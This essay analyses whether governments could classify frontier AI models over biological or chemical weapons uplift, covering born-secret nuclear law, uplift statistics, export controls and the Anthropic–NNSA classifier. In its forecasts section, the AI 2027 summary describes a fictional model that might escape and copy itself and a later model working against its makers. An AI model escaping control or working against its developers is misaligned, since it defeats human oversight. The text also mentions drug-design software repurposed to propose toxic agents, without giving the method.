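# Biological and chemical weapons uplift as a trigger for classifying frontier AI models

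## Born-secret information, weapons uplift and the parts of a model that could be classified

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A model that can help a student with biochemistry may also be able to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Governments have long classified dangerous technical knowledge, which legally limits it to people with a security clearance and a reason to see it. The United States took this furthest with nuclear weapons data. Some forecasters expected that once somebody showed that an AI model gave serious help with biological or chemical weapons, governments would classify the model, its weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run and alter the model) or its test results.

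Developers have since made decisions that come close to the trigger. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, activated protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because of weapons risk, and other developers later took similar steps. Each of these was a high-risk designation, meaning that a company decided, under its own safety policy, to treat a model as having dangerous capabilities and to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic described its designation as precautionary. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, but it had not shown that the model would.

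As of 6 December 2026, no government is publicly known to have classified an AI model because of biological or chemical risk. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, examines unreleased models more closely than outsiders knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The episode he describes in detail concerns encryption, and he does not suggest that biology was behind any of the rejections. Still, a government that classified a model could also classify the fact that it had done so. The lack of a known case is therefore good evidence that models on general sale have not been classified for this reason, but much weaker evidence about models that never reached the market.

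### Ordinary and born-secret classification

Ordinary classification requires a decision by an authorized official. Under Executive Order 13526, reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, the official may classify information after judging that its disclosure could damage national security, provided the official can identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. If the official has significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information must not be classified.

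For example, a planner types up a navy's schedule of port visits, and an officer with the right authority decides that an enemy could use it and marks it Secret. A retired sailor who watches the harbor and guesses the same dates holds no classified information, because nobody decided to classify his notes and they belong to him.

Born-secret information is classified from the moment it is created, without anyone deciding to classify it. US law treats a category of nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, this way, whoever creates it and even if they work only from public sources. The reference chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that a person without a clearance could create such information and then have no right to possess it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a nuclear weapon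 on paper in 1976 using only public sources, and reports that the government classified his work.

The rule exists because a new discovery in this field might matter so much that it must be controlled before an official notices it. The National Academies say this closes off a whole area of science and engineering from public scrutiny. The rule has also affected private publishers. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that in March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear program, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

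In practice, an official still has to decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, although in theory the decision only recognizes a status that the information already had. Energy Department rules from 1998 require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make this determination personally and in writing. The first such determination, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

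Restricted Data is also a narrow category. Most classified information that federal employees encounter is of the ordinary kind, according to the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010), and the born-secret rule is unique to nuclear data. Biology and chemistry have no counterpart, so a virologist's findings start out unclassified, as does a model trained on them. Treating AI models like nuclear weapons data would therefore require either a new law or stretching ordinary classification to cover things that private companies make and own.

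### How to read a claim of uplift

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a task, here making a weapon, that comes from using an AI model rather than other available sources. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains the term more loosely, as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Telling a novice something that is in any textbook counts as uplift under this looser definition but not under the stricter one.

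The same model can seem to pose an alarming risk or a minor one. Suppose, for example, two kinds of people try to make a weapon, some with a model and some with only books and the internet.

| | Success without a model | Success with a model | Absolute difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 percentage points | 2.5 |
| Trained specialists | 30% | 45% | 15 percentage points | 1.5 |

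The absolute difference is the second rate minus the first, and the ratio is the second divided by the first. A large ratio can go with a small absolute risk when the starting chance is tiny. The model raises a novice's chance of success from 2 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, which is a ratio of 2.5 but only three extra successes per 1,000 novices. Among 1,000 specialists, it adds 150 successes, despite the smaller ratio.

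A small absolute risk may still justify action. If ten novices try, the model adds 0.03 expected successes. If each success would kill 10,000 people, that is 300 expected deaths. The case for acting then depends on the number of attempts and the size of the harm, and the ratio includes neither.

Real trials are harder to interpret because they usually measure only part of the task. The essay *how to solve ai biosecurity* cites a ratio of 2.53 from Anthropic's May 2025 trials of Claude Opus 4. That figure describes performance on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and nobody in such a trial makes one. The novice's task in the table can be split into two steps, planning and laboratory work. If the model raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 50%, and the chance of carrying out the laboratory work stays at 1%, the overall chance rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, as in the table. The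 ratio is 2.5 for both the plan and the final outcome, but the absolute difference is 30 percentage points for the plan and 0.3 for the outcome.

How far it falls depends on how hard the laboratory work is, and specialists disagree about that. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, reject the common assumption that weapons work needs tacit knowledge, meaning skill people gain through hands-on practice and cannot easily put into words. If they are right, the 1% in the example is too low and the absolute risk is higher. They also object that existing tests overlook the help models give to people who already have skills, the case in the second row of the table.

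The starting rate is also hard to establish. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized a discussion in which experts said that uncertain biological data, variation between settings and tacit knowledge all make it hard to set a credible baseline. This uncertainty affects ratios most. If the true success rate of unaided novices were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the ratio in the table would double to 5, while the absolute difference would rise only from 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. A government that wanted to tie classification to "serious uplift" would have to specify the measure, the group of users and the baseline. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards.

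### What a government could make secret

"Classifying a model" can mean several things, and they would affect the company that sells it very differently.

If a government classified a model's weights, only cleared people could handle them, on approved computers. A company that keeps its weights private could no longer decide for itself which engineers and data centers may hold them. A company that publishes its weights for download could no longer release them. Zhang and Henderson make a similar distinction for nuclear information. If anyone can retrieve a secret from published weights, the weights themselves might count as born secret, since filtering is extremely difficult once others hold the model. If a company runs the model on its own machines and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would count. On that view, a company with good filters could keep selling access to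 a model whose weights it could not lawfully publish.

A government could instead restrict access to the model, so that only people with security clearances may query it. The company could then no longer sell access to the public, and would have to recover its training costs from its remaining customers, government agencies and their contractors.

If only the evaluation results were classified, the model could stay on the market, but the company could not tell customers, investors or outside researchers what the tests had found. The reports that developers publish with new models would lack the evidence of weapons risk that readers look for. Ordinary classification is much better suited to results from a government laboratory, because the government owns them, than to results that a company obtains at its own expense.

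A government could keep a test's questions and passing mark secret while leaving everything else open. The United States has done this for cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring those capabilities and setting the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not cover biology or chemistry. Developers may still sell their models, but they cannot be sure in advance where the threshold is. The think tank IAPS noted that the order leaves open which factors will determine whether a model is covered and how much the public will learn about them.

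Testers also withhold questions for reasons unrelated to national security. Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test, DualChem, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that was renamed in 2026 and tests AI models with developers' consent. Scale withholds the questions because models score misleadingly well on tests they have already seen, not because of classification. According to FedScoop, Scale did release overall results for about 30 models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%.

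Classifying the underlying research would cover training methods, scientific findings or the biological data from which models learn. It would reach further than classifying any other part of a model, since it would bind university scientists who have no commercial products. A company could keep its current products but might be unable to publish its research or share it with uncleared staff. Under the rules for ordinary classification, officials cannot classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security. They can also ask developers to pause research without classifying it. VandeHei reports that the administration asked developers to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

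### Controls that stop short of classification

Governments and companies have mostly dealt with dangerous models through measures other than classification, such as export controls. An export license governs who abroad, or which foreign nationals, may receive an item, and the item need not be secret at home. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, reports that on 12 June 2026 Washington required Anthropic to close access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AFP described this as the first time the government had used export controls to take a frontier model out of use. Ordinary users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Around the same time, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of such models to nuclear weapons, but the government had used trade law to restrict them.

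A domestic license, by contrast, is permission to release a product, and the product is public once the permission arrives. By its own terms, Executive Order 14409 creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system that grew out of it de facto licensing.

Under managed access, sensitive data or capabilities stay unclassified, but only vetted users can get them. Antipov writes that OpenAI accepted a strict form of this for GPT-5.6 when it agreed to admit customers only after the US government had checked each one. These customers need approval but not a security clearance.

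Governments also withhold documents without classifying them. The framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409 is unclassified but unpublished, while its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, as Constantin (2026) explained in August in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News found no change in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner found none in October.

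Finally, a developer can withhold details on its own initiative, though this binds nobody else, and a rival may publish the same finding the next day. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the nuclear precedent to the physicist Leo Szilard, who from February 1939 pressed colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. When they raised the matter with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary; the government would do nothing. By that June, a committee of scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication and sending the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. The lack of American articles itself led a Russian expert to conclude that the United States had classified the field. Congress did not pass the Atomic Energy Act, with its born-secret rule, until 1946. Biologists took a milder step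 in August 2002, when the American Society for Microbiology began screening papers submitted to its journals for information open to misuse.

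## What US law allows the government to make secret

The US government can keep nuclear weapons information secret no matter who produces it. It can classify information on other subjects only if the government owns or controls that information, or if it was produced by or for the government. Current law therefore gives the government little power to classify a private company's model on the grounds that the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, although the government can classify much of what its own testers learn about the model.

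### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 Act and remains in force, added weapon design and changed "fissionable material" to "special nuclear material" so that the category would include fusion fuel such as tritium. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified. Every part of it concerns nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy, so no plausible reading covers viruses or toxic chemicals.

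In the nuclear field, the restrictions apply no matter who produced the data or paid for the work. People may work out Restricted Data independently, but they may not share it with anyone who lacks authorization. Zhang and Henderson explain that sharing it is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law. Private companies have tended not to resist. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies in the mid-to-late 1960s to stop their research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four complied.

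The definition is broad because Congress considered a narrower one and abandoned it. Senator McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. One witness told the Senate that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion", and nobody found a workable line between them. News of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada then broke early in 1946. Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection, and it chose to control the whole subject.

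The rule is different for most new methods of separating isotopes, which scientists may study without any secrecy until the work shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. This rule requires a threshold and someone to check whether the work has reached it, so it resembles AI developers' safety policies more than the rest of the Atomic Energy Act does.

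### Ordinary classification and patents

Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, covers more than nuclear matters. Officials may use it to classify information about scientific matters relating to national security and about the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon would easily fall within these subjects. The obstacle is that the order applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls.

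The government neither owns nor produced the weights of a model that a company trained at its own expense. Holding a copy for testing does not give the government control of the weights under the order, though an official might argue that it does. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated the company's weights. The government could restrict access to its own copy, but the company could keep selling access to the original.

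If an agency pays a contractor to train a model, the weights are produced for the government, and an official can classify them on the usual grounds. Much the same applies if an agency further trains a commercial model on classified records, because the altered weights might reveal what was in the records. The order would not cover the original commercial model.

Whether the government can make a test result secret depends on who ran the test. A finding by CAISI or a national laboratory could be secret while the company's own finding about the same model and weapon appears in a public report. An agency can prevent this by requiring the company to agree to secrecy before lending it classified questions or telling it the scores. The company can refuse, but then it doesn't get them.

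Patent law gives the government more power over private work. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* mentions a 1917 statute that let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain privately developed inventions secret. Under its successor, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can show an application to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent, even if the government has no stake in the invention. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, but agencies can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation.

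The Act is poorly suited to AI models because it applies only when someone files a patent application. An applicant has to describe the invention, so a company that keeps its weights private has strong reason to treat them as a trade secret and not file. The Act could cover a new training method, or a laboratory process that scientists devised with a model's help, if the company tried to patent it. But it doesn't let the government impose secrecy on weights stored on a server or on the answers a model gives to customers.

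### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has only once gone to court to enforce the born-secret rule against a private party that refused to comply. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and he maintained that everything in the article came from unclassified sources, according to the First Amendment encyclopedia hosted by MTSU. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. *The H Bomb Case* reports that the government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, and the magazine refused.

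The trial judge, Robert Warren, first halted publication on 9 March after hearing both sides, as he recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until a full trial. According to the text quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the order barred the magazine from disclosing anything in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data. This let the government, a party to the case, decide how much of the article the order covered.

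Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe "cherished First Amendment rights", while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He restrained the magazine, though as far as he knew no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. His reasoning favors the government whenever the feared harm is large enough, even if it is unlikely, and a judge hearing a case about a pandemic weapon might find it just as persuasive.

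The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, and he heard the argument behind closed doors on 12 June, according to his June opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The ban nevertheless lasted more than six months. It ended after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government then dropped the case.

That left open whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. Warren had ruled only at a preliminary stage, his decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never considered the question. The government also lost control of the information despite winning its injunction, because the injunction covered only one magazine and somebody else had worked out the same things. An order against an AI developer would have the same limit if another developer had a similar model or if people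 had already downloaded the weights.

### Free speech and the need for Congress

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts might treat new restrictions on AI. Mark and Scher work at organizations concerned with AI risk and consider both licensing models and classifying research sound policies, so they are not describing the legal obstacles in order to oppose these policies.

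Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which an academic named Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get an export license to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that his software was speech. On their reading, the appeals court later distinguished between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, which only instructs a machine. They put weights in the second group, since nobody communicates ideas by discussing trillions of parameters one at a time. They put training algorithms in the first, because engineers write and discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Critics could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so a court cannot separate the model from the speech it produces. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the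 point.

In Mark and Scher's analysis, model output gets more protection. They doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker with rights, but a person who uses a model to write something is still speaking, and the audience has rights too. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Instructions for a biological weapon would also count as speech, and a law aimed at them would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think such a law could meet that standard, and they point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on material support for terrorist groups, even when the support was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack anyone.

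Classifying research would be much harder. If the government used a classification label to stop a scientist from publishing, courts would treat this as a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication, and would presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no demonstration of AI destruction that could support such a claim. Proof of uplift would help the government's case, but perhaps not enough. If a trial shows that novices with a model write better plans than novices without one, that is evidence of danger, but several uncertain steps separate a better plan from an attack.

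A licensing system would face a lower legal bar than secrecy. The government would need to set clear standards, decide promptly, allow appeals to the courts and bear the burden of justifying any refusal. Officials who worry about losing in court therefore have a reason to prefer requiring approval before release to imposing secrecy.

Either policy would require an act of Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency must point to clear authorization before it regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Mark and Scher find no existing power that would let an agency classify private AI research. They judge the Defense Production Act a poor fit because Congress wrote it to secure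 supplies for national defense, not to keep products off the market. President Biden based his 2023 executive order on AI on that Act.

The argument is strongest against a program covering the whole industry. It does not apply to the President's ordinary power to classify government information or rule out narrower action under other statutes, such as export control law.

Even with a new statute, an agency could be slow to act. White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before publication and another 90 afterwards, with one or two months of public comment in between. Approval to collect information from developers can take up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive these steps, and they note that rules on military or foreign affairs are already exempt from the public comment requirement.

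### Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

The government may not need a new statute for nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, where the government objected to a new combination of public facts. They think the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's output.

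The wording of the Atomic Energy Act supports them up to a point. Suppose a student asks a model how part of a weapon works and receives a correct answer that appears in no published source. The answer is data on the design of an atomic weapon, and the Act has no exception for data that come from a machine. But a model can also give wrong answers, and the student cannot tell which answers are correct. If the government objects only to the correct ones, it reveals which they are. Mark and Scher describe a similar difficulty in prosecuting leaks, where prosecutors may have to reveal more of a secret to prove that it has escaped.

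The Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally identify privately generated Restricted Data. This was manageable for one laser process in 2001, but a popular model gives millions of answers a day, so an official would have to rule on whole classes of answers or on the model itself. The rule also refers to information that "persons" generate, and a developer could argue that this doesn't cover text no person wrote.

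Intent is probably the weakest part of the government's case. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks would struggle to deny that it had reason to expect harm. They acknowledge that Warren more or less inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article. Another court would not have to do the same. A company has a good defense if it filters nuclear questions and asks the government to test its model, but a much weaker one if it publishes a model's weights after its own testers have found weapons information in the model.

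So the argument is plausible for a correct and new answer about nuclear weapons, and weaker the more the facts differ from that case. It does not apply to biology. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether controlling information is still the right tool once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments may do better to focus on later steps.

### The nuclear testing of Claude

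The Energy Department has worked with a developer instead of suing one. In April 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The testers began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on the market. Anthropic did not disclose the results.

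After a year of these tests, Anthropic and the NNSA built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported it on 21 August 2025. According to Anthropic, the NNSA used its test results to list indicators that separate these conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's staff. They turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically, and tested it on artificial prompts. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the program, and they repeated the process. The artificial prompts let them test the classifier even though the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations.

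In preliminary testing the classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80, yet across Claude's real traffic its false alarms could far outnumber the few true cases. Anthropic did find false alarms after deployment, when users discussed news from the Middle East, but a further step that summarizes several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was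 running.

The arrangement divided secret from public information much as existing law does. The government kept secret its test findings and the weapons knowledge behind the indicators. Anthropic kept its model and continued to sell it, and the public got the accuracy figures and an outline of the method. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream, through which AI companies develop common tests and safeguards. The case shows that the government can secretly test a commercial model for weapons risks without classifying the model, even in the nuclear field, where its legal powers are greatest. It is harder to judge how the government would react to an alarming result, because nobody outside the arrangement knows whether it got one.

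The partnership also depended on goodwill. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The dispute was about military use of Claude, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and did not involve the nuclear tests. The export order took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market that June, but Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on 1 July that both were about to return.

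### What a born-secret rule for biology or chemistry would require

Congress would first have to define which information is secret. This was easier for nuclear weapons because almost all the relevant knowledge came from one government project. The government also owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country, and for years it controlled everything from uranium mining to finished weapons. Biology and chemistry, by contrast, developed in universities, hospitals and private companies all over the world. A definition broad enough to cover every route to a weapon would also cover a good deal of vaccine research and industrial chemistry. A narrow one would have to describe the dangerous findings in some detail, and putting that description in a public statute would point people toward them.

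A rule modeled on the exception for isotope research could solve part of this problem. Work could stay open until it showed a reasonable potential for mass harm, with the exact threshold set in a classified guide. For an AI model, the trigger might be a set score on a secret government test. This would avoid making every biology paper a possible crime, but it would not strictly be a born-secret rule, because a model would become secret only after someone tested it.

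Congress would also have to put an agency in charge, give it power over private information, and provide security clearances so that scientists already doing the work could keep their own results. The 1954 Act allows the release of data that no longer pose an "undue risk" and requires continual review of what is secret, and a biological version would need both provisions. Biology's existing rules on publication would be little help as a model, because they do not make findings classified. The law would then have to pass the test for prior restraints, and the government would have to argue that publishing a particular finding would lead directly to disaster.

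Officials might prefer to ask developers for cooperation. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* cites the philosopher Sissela Bok's observation that the NSA tried to extend the born-secret idea to cryptography through voluntary agreement instead of legislation. An agreement with a few large developers would be quicker than a statute and raise fewer constitutional questions, but it would not bind a company that declined to sign.

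Mark and Scher propose nuclear-style secrecy for research into how to build AI, and they leave Congress to draft the law. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when an AI model raises questions under existing nuclear law. Neither work proposes a bill to make biological or chemical information born secret.

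## Forecasts and government plans before the first designations, 2022 to April 2025

In March 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, published evidence that AI software could propose chemical weapons. A Swiss government laboratory had asked the company to tell a security conference how people might misuse its software, which designs molecules and normally steers away from toxic ones. The staff made it favor toxicity instead. Urbina, Ekins and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reported that the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in less than six hours. These included known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that the software predicted to be more toxic.

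Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers were uneasy enough to stop before narrowing down the list. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software could readily help people develop a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the software could still speed up weapons development. The study could not settle the question because it did not compare people who had the software with people who did not, and the people running it were professional drug designers.

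The authors left details of their method out of the paper, though the journal's reviewers could see them. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details. Ekins recalls that publication took five months. Everyone involved acted without a government order, as did the physicists who held back fission papers in 1940.

Officials contacted the company quickly. Ekins lists contacts from the White House science office and National Security Council in March 2022, then from the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, in June. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited him to speak in August, and the FBI telephoned. His list includes requests for briefings and talks but no order to keep anything secret. The authors themselves suggested managed access, with waiting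 lists and an online interface that would limit what users could do.

The episode is weak evidence of how a government would treat a frontier model. The company's program resembled free software that anyone could already download, so classifying it would have achieved little.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known predictions that the US government would take charge of advanced AI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work as well as people can. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to follow soon after.

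He mentions AI "helping novices make bioweapons" and AI hacking critical systems by itself as examples of frightening demonstrations that might alarm officials, though he allows that it could be something else. In his account, such demonstrations add to a growing agreement among scientists, executives and officials that superintelligence is close, which leads the government to act. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies is fairly likely to be a major factor. A finding of biological uplift might therefore help bring about the project he predicts, but the project could also start without one.

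Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond late and clumsily and then move very fast, as it did with Covid in early 2020. He also described how slowly the atomic bomb project started. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, a committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 months later, and the full effort began only in December 1941. If officials took as long to act on AI, a warning in May 2025 would lead to a full project in the second half of 2027. His deadline has not yet passed, so the absence of a project in December 2026 does not show that he was wrong.

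He did not think the project had to involve outright nationalization. He expected AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility for handling highly classified information. They would be strictly vetted and constantly monitored.

The chapter does not explicitly say that officials would classify a model, but researchers would have little reason to work in a SCIF unless the weights and methods were secret. Companies would be free to develop civilian uses after the most dangerous period. His forecast is therefore about the most advanced systems of the late 2020s and does not imply that the government would withdraw a chatbot already on sale because it contained too much biological knowledge.

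Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable and says the open question is when it will start. He gives no probability, and he concedes that much depends on warning shots and on how agreement forms. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by presenting AI as a matter of national security, he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. If officials did start a project after reading him, his forecast would be partly self-fulfilling.

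*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the historical comparison. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private inventors and companies developed it and the government remained a customer. The essay makes the same point about explosives, steel and computing, and argues that nationalizing an industry is costly and unnecessary for keeping national secrets or a technological lead. But an AI model is easier to steal than an electricity industry, because anyone who copies the model's weights has the model. The disagreement is largely about whether future AI will be more like a general industrial technology or a weapon that one side could steal.

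### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. It was published in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is a better test of the link between uplift and classification than Aschenbrenner's chapter, because its characters discover severe uplift.

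In the AI 2027 scenario, the first warning comes in late 2025, when OpenBrain's model Agent-1 could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The company reassures the government that the model will refuse such requests, and later releases it.

The second comes in July 2027, shortly before OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators train a copy further on public data about biological weapons and find it frighteningly good at instructing amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain sells access to the model anyway, because the safeguards are extremely hard to get around while the model runs on the company's own servers.

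In the story, a finding of extreme uplift does not lead officials to take a model off the market, let alone classify it, because the danger lies in the weights, which they believe are secure.

Secrecy grows in the story, but for other reasons. In January 2027 OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 because the model might be able to escape and copy itself, and because the company wants to use it for its own research. Only a small circle knows its full abilities, including a few dozen officials, who are most interested in its hacking skills. Somebody suggests nationalizing the company, but the President only adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract. China then steals the model's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone working on the company's models.

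The government takes more control in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that a later model may be working against its makers. The leaked evaluations also show that the model has extreme biological weapons capabilities, but AI 2027 attributes the government's decision to fears about the model's loyalty, the company's power and job losses. Officials join a committee that helps to manage OpenBrain. Before then, nobody formally classifies a model, although the clearances and restricted circle have much the same effect.

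The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They based their forecast through 2026 mainly on existing trends and warned that it became much less certain after that. They did not give separate odds for the clearances or the committee, so their confidence in either is unclear.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected hacking to cause alarm before biology did. He gives three reasons in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he speaks only for himself: AI was improving especially fast at programming, hacking requires no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He predicted intense pressure on the government to step in once AI mastered cyberwarfare, and restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download. He expected AI companies to stay privately owned but be of close interest to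 the security services, like uranium miners, rather than be fully nationalized.

Alexander thought this would be good for biosafety because some regulatory framework might already exist by the time AI mastered biological weapons. If he is right, officials would already have rules and testing arrangements when they received proof of uplift, and would have less reason to improvise a new secrecy regime. The classified cyber benchmark of June 2026 fits the order he predicted.

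### Other calls for secrecy

Most other writers who expected or wanted a secret government project in this period worried about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and expresses little doubt that the government needs to respond. It cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". A government that accepted this argument would want to protect a model because it was valuable, even if it were useless to a terrorist.

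Some people in online discussions predicted classification outright. One expected that AI would become the leading US national security issue by 2026 or 2027, and that officials would classify a great deal of important information about it soon afterwards. The reasons given were the money flowing into AI, the attention of intelligence chiefs and existing controls on chip exports, and did not include biological weapons.

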